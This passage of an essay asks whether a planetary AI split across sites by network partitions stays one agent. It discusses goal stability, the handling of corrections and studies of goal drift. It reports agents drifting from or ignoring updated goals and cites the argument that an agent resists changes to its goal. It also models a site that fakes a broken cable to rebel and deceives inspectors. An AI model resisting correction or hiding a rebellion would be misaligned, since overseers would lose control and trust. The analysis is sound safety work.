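| The sites exchange signals and then choose together | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |

If each site follows its own signal, they choose the same fuel only half the time. If both always choose A, they always match, and each site's choice agrees with its signal half the time. With full communication, the sites gain 16 when their signals agree. When the signals differ, the best they can do is choose the same fuel and gain 13, so the average is 14.5.

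Without communication, no rule can average more than 13, even if it uses random choices. The sites have the same goal, so conflicting goals don't explain the 1.5 shortfall.

A single one-way message recovers the whole 1.5. Ireland follows its own signal and tells Singapore what it chose, and Singapore chooses the same. If the link loses a fraction q of messages, and Singapore follows its own signal whenever it hears nothing, the average gain is 14.5 − 3.5q. That is better than "always A" as long as q is below about 43%. The generals couldn't use an unreliable link because they refused any risk of attacking alone, but these sites can accept an occasional mismatch.

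The best rule also depends on how much local evidence is worth. If matching a signal gained 6 instead of 3, following signals would average 17 and "always A" would average 16. In this example, a fixed common rule is better when matching a signal gains less than half as much as making matching choices.

*Economic Theory of Teams*, by the economists Marschak and Radner, studies what information each member of a team should have and how each should act on it. A team is a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who make different decisions and may know different things. An AI whose sites all have the same final goal would be a team in this sense. Team theory can be used to calculate the value of communication even when nobody has any reason to lie or compete. In the fuel example, a reliable link is worth 1.5.

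Finding the best rules becomes far harder when the sites make a series of decisions. Suppose each site makes ten decisions, each between two options, and receives a new signal, A or B, before each one. It could face 2,046 different sequences of past signals, and a complete plan must specify a choice for each of them. That gives each site 2^2046 possible plans, a number with 616 digits. Many of these problems have shortcuts, but computer scientists have proved that any program able to solve every problem of this kind must, in the hardest cases, take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The problem appears to be easier when sites share all their information at every step, because they can then plan as a single agent.

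A superintelligence would rarely need the best plan, and it could prepare good ones long before any link failed. But it couldn't expect to find the best plan for every partition just by thinking harder.

### Copies that predict one another

In an AI made of copies, each site could store a working model of the others and consult it when the link fails, an option human teams lack. This is most useful when the sites need to make the same choice and it doesn't matter much which one. In the fuel example, "always B" is just as good as "always A", so two strangers who hadn't discussed it might pick different rules. Two copies that run the same program on the same facts, with the same random numbers, will pick the same one.

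Copies can therefore work out what they would have agreed on, which could help in situations nobody foresaw. In the earlier example, Ireland and Singapore each let a seed store fail because each assumed the other store would survive. If each had asked which store the AI would have chosen to save, using only what both sites knew before the partition, both might have answered "Norway". Ireland would then have repaired the Norwegian store, and the wheat would have survived.

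But this works only if the sites ignore their new observations. Ireland can use its model to predict that Singapore would choose A after one signal and B after the other, but not to find out which signal Singapore received. Prediction can therefore get the sites to 13 but not to 14.5. If each site uses its own signal to choose, they are likely to disagree again.

It can also be unclear which facts both sites have. Suppose Virginia's last message reached Singapore, but the link failed before Singapore could acknowledge it. Singapore has the message, but Virginia doesn't know that. The sites face the generals' problem again when they decide whether to include the message in working out what they would have agreed. They could have a standing rule to ignore everything since the last midnight before the failure. If the link fails at noon, after a morning of successful acknowledgements, they can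 be almost certain which older facts they share. But if it fails very close to midnight, they may disagree about which midnight applies.

Detailed prediction also takes a lot of computing power. A full simulation of another site needs about as much as the site itself, so Singapore would need four times its own capacity to simulate all the others at full speed. The simulated Virginia would be simulating Singapore, which would be simulating Virginia, and so on. The sites can avoid this regress if each works out one joint plan from the facts they share and then carries out its own part.

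The predictions get worse as the copies learn. Singapore's model describes Virginia as it was when they last exchanged updates, but Virginia may since have changed how it weighs evidence or makes plans. At a million times human speed, a day-long partition would give each site the equivalent of about 2,700 years to think. By the end, the copies might reason quite differently about their final goal, even if it stayed the same.

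The sites could limit this drift by keeping an old version of their program and using it only for joint decisions. Each site could keep learning and still calculate exactly what the old version would choose at the other sites, given the same facts. Regular updates would keep that version reasonably current, but a partition would stop the updates just when the sites needed to rely on it. If Singapore then discovered a serious mistake in the old version's reasoning, it would have to choose between a decision it thought was better and one that Virginia could predict.

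## Fixed goals and goals that can be revised

A final goal that never changes is the easiest thing for a divided AI to keep the same everywhere. Gilbert and Lynch exclude from the CAP theorem any service that needs no coordination among its servers, and give the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. Their proof requires a server that cannot determine which of two values another server has recorded. Nobody can record a new value of π, so this situation can't arise, even when a server is cut off. The same is true of a final goal that the designers have fixed permanently and copied to every site.

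A partition alone can't change a fixed goal, which is the best reason to doubt that a broken link would turn one AI into two with different aims. Sites with the same goal can still act in conflict for lack of information, for example by choosing incompatible fuels or promising the same ship twice.

### Keeping the copies intact

The copies also have to last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years or longer. This is partly because digital information can be copied exactly, and machines holding several copies can find and repair errors by comparing them.

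A site can protect its goal against bit flips by keeping five copies on separate machines, comparing them bit by bit once a year, and restoring whichever value most of the copies have. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies of the same bit flip between comparisons. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, the probability of this is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷. For a goal a billion bits long, that means about one uncorrected error every 100 million years. The site can do this alone, so a partition doesn't interrupt it.

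A software bug or an attacker could still alter all five copies together. Sites can guard against this by exchanging fingerprints, short numbers computed from the whole file that almost certainly change if any bit does. If Singapore's and Sydney's fingerprints differ during the partition, there is no majority to show which file is correct, but each site can still check its own file against a digital signature that the designers made when they fixed the goal. An attacker who had also replaced the checking program might go unnoticed until the link returned.

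However, these methods protect a file, and the AI's goal is safe only if that file determines what the AI pursues. This requires the goal to be complete, independent of later input, interpreted the same way at every site and unaffected by what the sites learn, and each of these conditions can fail.

### Goals that depend on news

Suppose the designers want the AI to respect people's values, but it is still learning them. It will put cameras in public places only if most people would accept them. Before the partition, it asks 1,000 people, and 500 say yes. During the partition, the western sites ask another 1,000, of whom 700 say yes, and the eastern sites ask a different 1,000, of whom 400 say yes. The west now estimates support at 60% (1,200 of 2,000) and installs cameras. The east estimates it at 45% (900 of 2,000) and doesn't. The sites act on opposite conclusions about what people value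 until the link returns, when they can pool the interviews and find that 1,600 of 3,000 people, or 53%, would accept the cameras.

Deference causes a more direct problem. If the goal is to carry out a council's latest instruction, the instruction can change while the wording of the goal stays the same. The latest instruction is a record that someone can update elsewhere, so the CAP theorem applies to it in full. Suppose the council tells the site in Ireland to put the recovery of fish stocks ahead of food production. If the site in Singapore doesn't receive the instruction until the next day, it will spend the day maximising the catch.

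In both cases, the two sides arguably still share a goal, either respecting people's values or obeying the council, and differ only in what they know. Whether they differ in goals or only in knowledge doesn't change the effect on fish stocks while the link is down, but it matters a good deal once the link returns. A Singapore site that wants to obey the council will welcome the new instruction, while one that pursues food production for its own sake has a reason to resist, because an AI that cares more about fish stocks will produce less food. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goal from change, since its future self will act on whatever goal it then has.

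Designers therefore have a reason to keep the fixed part of the goal small and leave the rest to instructions and beliefs. Doctors who bled their patients could correct their mistake by learning more about disease, without changing their goal of healing. An AI that valued bloodletting for its own sake could learn everything about medicine and still keep bleeding patients.

### The same words with a different meaning

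A goal refers to things in the world, and an AI may change its mind about what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

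de Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one and valuing it accordingly. If U gives the value of each old state and φ translates new states into old ones, the value of a new state x is U(φ(x)). (When a new state corresponds to a mixture of old ones, the agent averages their values.) To choose φ, a program searches for the translations that let each model best predict what the other would predict.

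He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. The best result from ten runs matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the goal survived. But it matched the new middle position about equally with the two old inner positions. If the goal had been to stand in the third position from the left, the new fourth position would have satisfied it fully and the new third position about half.

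The search started from random values and found several different solutions that small changes couldn't improve. Two sites that ran it separately could therefore settle on different translations. They could avoid this by using the same random numbers, but during a partition they may also have different evidence and adopt different models. Suppose the goal is to preserve every species. The Singapore site studies bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the boundaries between species are often unclear, and decides to preserve distinct families of genes instead. The Virginia site continues to count species. Their goal files are still identical, so comparing the files' fingerprints would not reveal the difference.

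An agent could avoid ontological crises by defining its goal in terms of its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders care about. Such a goal would be worse in an AI made of copies. If every copy had the goal "maximise the reward I receive", the copy in Singapore would maximise Singapore's reward and the copy in Virginia would maximise Virginia's, so they would compete for anything that raised one site's reward at the other's expense, even though they were identical.

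### When learning changes the goal

An AI could keep its goal in a separate file that its learning process can't alter. Today's language models have no such file. Whatever goals they have come partly from their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and partly from written instructions. Learning can change the effect of both.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves through experience. One coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved a summary of the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when given the summaries, although its weights hadn't changed. Other models in the study changed their weights by training on problems they had generated, and they also became less safe. A refusal rate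 isn't a direct measure of a final goal, but the drop shows that useful lessons from one kind of work can weaken a restriction that appears nowhere in those lessons.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating personal assistants with identical twins that couldn't update themselves. After feedback on everyday tasks, the self-updating assistants could rewrite their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze them and gave both versions new tasks. Across all the candidate safety tests the researchers tried, the self-updating assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). On a set of 720 tests, the self-updating assistants failed 316 and the twins failed none, but that contrast is exaggerated because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin passed and the updated assistant failed.

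The failures often came from an assistant applying a sensible shortcut too widely. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to, instead of by default. In a planetary AI, each site could pick up different such habits from its local work. The Singapore site might learn from running ports that urgent requests don't need confirmation, while the São Paulo site might learn from running hospitals that they do.

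The sites could stop learning whenever they lost contact, but that also has a drawback. In the 720 tests, the self-updating assistants completed 47.2% of their tasks and the twins 35.7%. A site that stopped learning during a partition could not adapt to an unfamiliar emergency, when adapting would be most useful.

### Measurements of goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment firm whose shares were managed by an AI agent. The agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score was the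 share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60% would give a score of 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models tested scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal. The researchers also had agents pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of this, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

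To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. The agents seemed to be imitating their own earlier behaviour. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but this tendency would matter for separated copies, because after a day apart each would have different behaviour to imitate.

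Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered well in a second test, in which agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room. If a planetary AI had the same weakness, Virginia could pick up Singapore's drift by reading Singapore's full log after a partition. It might be safer for the two sites to exchange observations and decisions without the reasoning behind them.

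In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that agents generally drifted towards values that their training had already made strong. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, with comments in the code that contained arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini obeyed an efficiency rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run in favour of security. It showed no such drift when the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1 was a partial exception to the general pattern, as it also drifted away from privacy.

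This is partly reassuring for an AI made of copies. If every copy has the same underlying values, similar pressures should push them all the same way, so they might drift together. But the two sides of a partition would probably face different pressures, and an attacker could choose those pressures. An attacker who wanted the Singapore side to abandon a rule might succeed by sending it a series of fake security warnings.

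Long tasks also create simpler ways to lose a goal. An agent that runs for a long time has to summarise its history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes how this can erase a safety rule that hasn't come up recently. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal has disappeared from the agent's working text and cases where it is still there but the agent has lost track of which object it concerns. Rereading a protected copy of the goal would help when the text is missing, but it might not help the agent identify the right object.

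All this evidence has limits. The investment and coding tests used goals set by a prompt, and Arike and colleagues point out that they didn't study goals that a model acquires in training. The models tested are also weaker than today's best, and models improved rapidly between the 2025 and 2026 tests. A superintelligence might notice and correct its own drift. The results still show that identical starting instructions don't guarantee identical goals in systems that learn or carry a long history.

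It can also be hard to tell drift from good judgement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes it as an open problem to distinguish an agent that has reprioritised because of new intelligence from one that has misread its commander's intent. A reunited AI would have an advantage over a military tester because it could give Singapore and Virginia the same facts and ask both what they would do. If they still disagreed, missing information wouldn't explain it, although a difference in skill or reasoning methods might.

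### A correction that reaches one side

Sometimes the makers want the goal to change. Suppose version 1 of the goal covers the welfare of everyone alive today, and the makers realise they should have included future generations. The link to Singapore and Sydney fails at noon. At 13:00, version 2 reaches Ireland, which passes it on to Virginia and São Paulo. What happens next depends on the rule for adopting corrections.

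| Rule | Western sites | Eastern sites | Could each side adopt a different version 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sites must approve | Keep version 1 and wait | Keep version 1 | No |
| A majority must approve | Switch to version 2 | Keep version 1, which is now stale | No |
| Each site adopts a correction at once | Switch to version 2 | Keep version 1, which is now stale | Yes |

If all five sites must approve a revision, they all keep the same goal, but the western sites spend the day serving a goal they know its makers have rejected. They might approve a mine that poisons a river for centuries, because version 1 gives no weight to the people who will live there later. A short partition delays the correction, but a destroyed site would block it indefinitely because it can never approve.

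With a majority rule, the west can switch because it has a quorum. Two versions are then in use, but version 2 has replaced version 1, and the east will adopt it when the link returns. The rule works less well if the correction reaches Singapore instead. Singapore and Sydney would then know about the mistake but lack the quorum to fix it, and the three western sites wouldn't learn of it until the link returned.

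Adopting corrections immediately has the same result as majority rule in this case, and it would also let Singapore act on a correction that arrived there. But it would let each side adopt a different correction, and it makes an attack easier, since anyone who got a false correction accepted at one site could change the goal at every site it could reach.

Because of the generals' problem, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that all the sites switch together. If the link fails just after Singapore sends the fifth approval, Virginia can adopt version 2, but Singapore doesn't know whether the other sites approved.

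The AI could prevent two versions from being in use at once by treating the goal as a lease. Each site could act on version 1 for six hours after the last confirmation that it was still current. The west would wait until 18:00 before acting on version 2, by which time the east would have stopped acting on version 1. For another five hours, the west would be left with a goal it knows to be wrong. If the partition lasted until noon the next day, the east would go 18 hours without a goal it could act on. The east would also stop in every other partition of more than six hours, whether or not anyone had changed the goal.

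A site whose lease had run out needn't stop completely. It could continue with work that almost any plausible correction would endorse, such as supplying hospitals, and postpone anything hard to reverse, such as the mine. This seems better than either stopping or carrying on as normal, though the site would have to guess what kind of mistake its makers might discover, which it wouldn't have to do if its goal were fixed, like calculating π.

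A site also has to act on a correction once it arrives. Better communication can't ensure this, and some AI agents have failed to do it. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched too. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a similar failure with facts and constraints, in which an agent acts on an old version even though the text it was given includes the update.

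### When both sides revise the goal

Now suppose that sites may adopt corrections immediately and each side receives a different one. Version 1 gives the welfare of a future person half the weight of a living person's. During the partition, the west raises this weight to 0.9 and the east lowers it to 0.1. The AI needs a way to return to a single goal.

Under a **last write wins** rule, every site would adopt the later revision of the goal, whatever the merits of the two revisions. Judged by its own new goal, each side would do better if its own revision survived, so both the east and the west have a reason to reissue their revisions just before the link returns. The AI's final goal could then depend on which side reissued its revision last.

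The designers could use **fixed precedence**, ranking the sites in advance so that, say, a revision from Virginia always beats one from Singapore. The result then doesn't depend on the order in which the sites exchange messages. Singapore's revision is also provisional from the start, so the AI there can avoid drastic steps based on it. But if the better correction reached Singapore, the AI would discard it, and attackers would know which site to capture.

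Ranking the people who issue corrections seems better than ranking the sites that receive them. An instruction from the full council could override one from a committee, regardless of which site received each. But the council would need its own rule for partitions, because the same broken cable might separate its members. If each half could issue instructions in the council's name, the AI could receive conflicting orders of equal rank.

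The two sides could compromise by averaging their weights. Averaging 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, which both sides had just rejected. That could still be the right answer if their reasons were equally good, but the average is the same whatever the reasons are. Some revisions also have no midpoint. For example, if one side has forbidden the AI to alter human genes and the other has required it to remove inherited diseases, following each rule halfway may satisfy neither side.

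Compromises can also depend on the order in which groups meet, as averaged beliefs do. If three groups have values a, b and c, averaging a with b and then averaging the result with c gives (a + b + 2c)/4, so the last group to join has twice the influence of each of the others. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (Gillespie, 2026) studies this problem for the weights of neural networks, where a future AI's goals might well be stored. Gillespie tested 26 methods of merging networks, and none had all three of the properties of being commutative, associative and idempotent. All but one failed to be associative, which is also why the average above depends on order.

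His solution resembles pooling observations and recomputing beliefs from them. The sites pool their original contributions. Each site then sorts the full collection into a standard order and computes one merged network from it. The results are identical if the sites' processors, software and rounding rules match exactly. Simulated groups of 100 machines reached the same result after a partition.

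If averaging produces a bad goal, though, every site will have the same bad goal. Gillespie's system also keeps a contribution if one site adds it while another withdraws it. That is reasonable for research groups that share their models, but with goals, a harmful value would survive if the west withdrew it while the east was adding it again.

A more cautious approach is to treat both revisions as proposals. When the link returns, all five sites go back to version 1, the last version they shared, and keep it until a majority has considered the reasons for each change. Until then, the AI would act on a goal that both sides consider mistaken, but the sites would at least share that goal and have a procedure for improving it.

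The east may not agree to return to version 1, because doing so would be a loss by the standard of its new goal. It will go back willingly only if its revision left intact a deeper commitment to settle differences this way. If the east also rewrote the rule for settling differences, the two sides may have no procedure that both accept. *Metagoals Endowing* (Goertzel, 2024) distinguishes goal stability, in which a system keeps its top-level goals as it changes, from moderated goal evolution, in which it may change them within limits. An AI spread over many sites could have a goal of the second kind only if the limits themselves were stable. The rule for revising the goal would have to be constant, complete, independent of later input, understood the same way at every site, and protected from change through learning.

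### Whether to leave the goal open

A goal that nobody can revise needs none of these procedures, but any mistakes in it remain. Comparing copies wouldn't reveal a mistake the designers made at the start, because every copy would contain it. If someone corrected the mistake in one copy, the error-correction system would treat that copy as damaged and restore the original.

A goal that is open to correction has a different weakness, because every opportunity to revise it is also an opportunity to revise it badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fixed goal contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that the makers of a revisable goal would find and fix any such mistake, but that each year there is a probability r that an attack, a faulty revision or a badly handled partition ruins the goal for good. Over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin is

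1 − (1 − r)^1000

If r is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63%, and the fixed goal is much safer. If r is 0.001%, the chance is about 1%, and the revisable goal is safer. The two are equally safe when r is roughly 0.01%. Good rules for partitions would lower r. Nobody knows the real figures, but the choice depends on how long the AI is expected to last as well as on how confident the designers are in their first attempt.

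The designers could also leave the goal open to revision for a limited time, perhaps a century, and then close it. With r at 0.1% a year, the risk over 100 years is about 9.5%, and they would have had that time to find mistakes. If every site stopped accepting changes on a set date, a site that was cut off at the time could miss the last correction and be stuck with the old version permanently. It would be safer to make the closure part of the final revision, so that a site that hadn't received the revision could still accept it.

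## Whether a divided system is still one singleton

A site can have old facts, a conflicting plan or an outdated version of the goal and still be part of the same AI. But the differences could also grow until the AI is no longer a single agent. One argument concludes that a planetary AI can't avoid this:

1. A superintelligence that rules a planet must run at many distant sites.
2. Some sites will sometimes lose contact with the others.
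3. The AI must keep acting everywhere, including at sites that are cut off.
4. Its parts will therefore act on stale or divergent states.
5. Parts that act on different states become separate agents.
6. If the top level consists of separate agents, there is no singleton.

Several authors defend parts of this argument. Henson (2012) writes in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if delays keep much of it unaware of the current situation. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) discuss hypothetical AIs that draw their energy from around giant black holes in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*. They suggest that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such an AI is one intelligence or a loose federation.

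Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, relies most directly on the theorems, applying both the CAP theorem and the 1985 consensus theorem to an AI that works through distant copies of itself. Takahashi concludes that the theorems limit how quickly a distributed system can guarantee a response, so an AI can't keep gaining on its rivals just by adding copies. This makes it harder for a singleton to arise among competitors, but it doesn't show that an established one would break up.

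### Three designs that avoid the conclusion

A designer can block the argument by keeping all decisions in one place, making cut-off sites wait, or letting them act within limits.

| Design | Claim it rejects | What Singapore does during a partition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site makes all decisions | The AI must run at many distant sites | Its machines stop or follow their last orders | Resilience |
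| Cut-off sites wait | The AI must keep acting everywhere | It postpones anything that needs a joint decision | Speed |
| Cut-off sites act within limits | Different states make separate agents | It uses its own budget and powers | Control |

Like Bostrom, Henson expects very fast minds to gather in one place. He imagines communities about 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling, each with up to 28 million minds running a million times faster than a human. A singleton that did all its thinking in one such place could not split in two, but anyone who destroyed the place would destroy the singleton. A backup elsewhere would reduce that risk, but it might mistake a broken cable for the destruction of the main site and take over, leaving two sites in control. Concentration also limits the AI's resources. Curtis and colleagues describe a trade-off between compact designs, which have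 shorter delays, and extended ones, which can collect more energy.

Making cut-off sites wait lets the AI remain spread across many places. Takahashi accepts that a system can often avoid the difficulties in the theorems if it can wait long enough for a failure to be repaired. How much harm the wait does depends on whether anyone can exploit it. Takahashi argues that to dominate other agents, an AI must predict their behaviour further ahead than both their reaction time and the communication delay. By that reasoning, a site that might have to wait a day should have prepared for whatever its opponents could do in that time.

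If cut-off sites are allowed to act within limits, each can spend its own share of a budget and use powers that no other site has. Some of their work, such as recording observations, needs no limits. But nobody can adjust a site's limits while it is out of reach, and limits that suited an ordinary day may be badly wrong in an emergency. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that settlements in space will have to work this way, each with some authority of its own, because a habitat can't pause its life support during a legal dispute.

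These designs can be combined. For example, a planetary AI might make its sites wait before appointing a successor but let each site run its own ports.

### How to count agents

Sites can work at cross purposes just because they have different information, and that alone doesn't make them two agents. Any further reason to count them as separate depends on what makes something one agent.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. They ask whether this is one agent, because the copies started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. They focus on legal liability and argue that the law should look for stable units with coherent goals, since penalties can deter only something that has goals to protect.

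Their approach suggests a test for the five sites. Suppose a court took away some of Singapore's fuel. If the loss would matter as much to Virginia as to Singapore, the penalty would influence both, and they would count as one agent for the court's purposes. Sites that shared a final goal and a stock of fuel would pass even with the cable cut, but they would fail if Singapore had come to value its own fuel for its own sake.

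Philosophers might be more interested in whether the AI has a single experience. Takahashi draws on integrated information theory, according to which experience is unified only if a system's parts are closely coupled. If that theory is right, cutting the cable might turn one experience into two, or there may never have been just one. The number of buildings that house the system doesn't settle how many experiences there are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that several servers may process a single conversation with today's AI, while one server handles many conversations at once. It suggests first identifying the relevant patterns of activity, then finding the hardware that carries them.

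A singleton needs a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions, and enough control to have them carried out. It doesn't need a unified experience. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and few people think a republic has experiences of its own.

Decision-making and control can fail separately. Under majority rule, only one side of a partition can make joint decisions, so the two sides can't make competing ones. But if the western sites decide to cut a tax in Indonesia, the Singapore site won't receive that decision until the link returns. Decision-making is still unified, but control over half the planet has lapsed for a day. If both sides could appoint a successor, decision-making could split as well, even if they had exactly the same values.

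Some definitions of a single mind allow for temporary separation. In *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones suggests that a hivemind could "splinter" and keep acting quickly, provided that a later repair process brought all its parts to agree on what had happened. Without such a process, scijones wouldn't call it a single mind. On this view, the five sites can remain one mind through a day apart, but whether they have may depend on whether they reach that agreement after they reconnect.

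*Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) considers the opposite process, in which digital minds that communicate closely enough blend into one. It describes the resulting group mind as pursuing aligned objectives without destructive competition or war. By that standard, promising the salvage ship to two countries is only a mistake, but Singapore would look much more like a second agent if it blocked the harbour to stop Virginia from taking the ship back.

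### Delays for very fast minds

An AI might also fragment while its network is still working, if its parts think so fast that messages seem to take very long to arrive. Henson suggests that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, though he isn't sure how far this applies to uploaded minds. He calculates that for people running a million times faster than today, a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would take 2,169 years of subjective time, which he thinks is too long for a single political community.

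That figure is much too high. Light crosses the diameter of the Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, so a reply takes about 33 minutes. For a system running at a million times human speed, that is equivalent to 63 years, a long wait but within a human lifetime.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Henson On Ems* that people had integrated cultures even when messages took weeks, and that there are many cultures today although everyone can talk almost instantly. He accepts that fast minds close enough to chat easily might form some kind of unit, but expects important interactions on larger scales too. He adds that running a million times faster should cost about a million times more, which many minds might be unable to afford.

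If societies can hold together with weeks of delay, the Earth isn't too large for a unified AI, even one that thinks a million times faster than humans. At that speed, the longest wait for a reply by fibre on Earth is a little over two subjective days. A reply from the Moon takes about a month, which is near the limit. A reply from Mars takes roughly 12 to 85 years, depending on where the planets are, which is far beyond it. But at a thousand times human speed, a reply from Mars takes between four days and a month. A singleton can choose how fast its parts think, so it could slow down the ones that most need to agree.

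Human history is an uncertain guide here. Roman governors had ambitions of their own, while copies of an AI might all have the same fixed goal and tolerate much longer communication delays. But if the copies can rewrite how they reason between messages, which governors couldn't do, they might diverge faster than any province did, especially if they can also revise their goals.

### Bostrom's two powers during a partition

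Bostrom's definition gives a singleton two powers, and a partition affects them differently. One is effective control over the major features of its domain. Suppose the western sites change the fishing rules for the whole Pacific while Singapore and Sydney are cut off and still enforcing the old ones. For a day the AI can't change the rules there, but its old rules remain in force and nobody else can replace them. That seems close enough to effective control, since governments often need more than a day to put a new law into effect. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. Such an AI would seldom need to change anything urgently.

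A singleton's other power, to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, is harder to maintain. If the eastern sites may use force only with a majority's approval, an attacker in Asia can cut the cable first and then face no resistance. If Singapore may use force on its own, it can defend the region, but it would be much more dangerous if it turned against the other sites. Every power that helps a cut-off site deal with outsiders also makes it a greater threat to the rest of the system.

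Whether the AI still has this power depends partly on what "prevent" means. On a strict reading, the AI stops being a singleton as soon as Singapore could rebel successfully, even if Singapore stays loyal. On a looser reading, it remains a singleton if the other four sites could defeat a rebellion after it began. The looser reading fits ordinary ideas of political power better, since a government can be supreme without being able to stop every plot before it starts. It still requires every site, and every group of sites likely to be cut off together, to be too weak to win.

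If the two sides became independent rivals, neither would be a singleton. Bostrom writes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but that a world government wouldn't count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Two rival halves of a planet would be well within reach of each other.

### A rebellion that looks like a broken cable

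If Singapore wanted to break away, it could switch off its own link. Virginia would receive nothing, just as it would after an earthquake or a software fault. Let D be the time the other sites need to discover the rebellion, R the time they need to respond, and G the time Singapore needs to become too strong to stop. The AI can defeat the rebellion if

D + R < G

Fast thinking shortens G only up to a point. A very fast Singapore could plan a great deal in a day, but it couldn't build new factories or weapons that quickly. Takahashi notes that improving physical infrastructure depends on experiments, and that each experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies. So G depends heavily on what Singapore controls at the start. G could be a few minutes if Singapore already commands an arsenal, but is more likely to be months or years if it has only computers and cranes.

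On Earth, D can be fairly short. An airliner can carry inspectors from Virginia to Singapore in about 17 hours, and satellites can photograph the site sooner. A loyal site would welcome the inspectors, but a disloyal one would have to deceive them or turn them away, and turning them away would reveal that something was wrong. Sydney might also notice a rebellion in Singapore, although it couldn't report one until it had a link to the west. Cut-off sites that can watch each other are therefore safer than a site cut off alone.

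The length of the silence is also evidence of whether Singapore has rebelled. Suppose faults cut Singapore off ten times a year and it would rebel once a century, or 0.01 times a year. When the link first goes dead, the chance of rebellion is about 0.01/10.01, or 0.1%. Now suppose engineers repair all but one in a thousand faults within a day. Faults that last longer than a day then occur 0.01 times a year, as often as rebellions. If a rebel would stay silent for at least a day, the chance of rebellion rises to 50% after a day of silence, and it would be higher if engineers repaired more of the faults within a day.

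The other sites have to decide how to act on such odds. If they attack Singapore after a day, they may be attacking a loyal site with a broken cable. Singapore can make the same calculation about them and may prepare its defences, which would look like a rebellion in a satellite photograph. The sites could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what a cut-off site may do. For example, it might have to leave its heavy weapons in the open, where satellites can count them.

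A disloyal site could keep sending ordinary reports while it prepared in secret, as a site with a Byzantine fault might. A partition helps such a site mainly because it no longer has to send reports that the others could check.

### What to check when the link returns

After reconnecting, the sites will need to find out what happened while they were apart. The easiest evidence for Virginia to obtain is a matching fingerprint of Singapore's program and goal. It is also the least reliable, because it proves little if an attacker controls the machine that calculates it. Virginia needs evidence from a source Singapore doesn't control, such as a report from tamper-resistant hardware or from inspectors who examine the machines.

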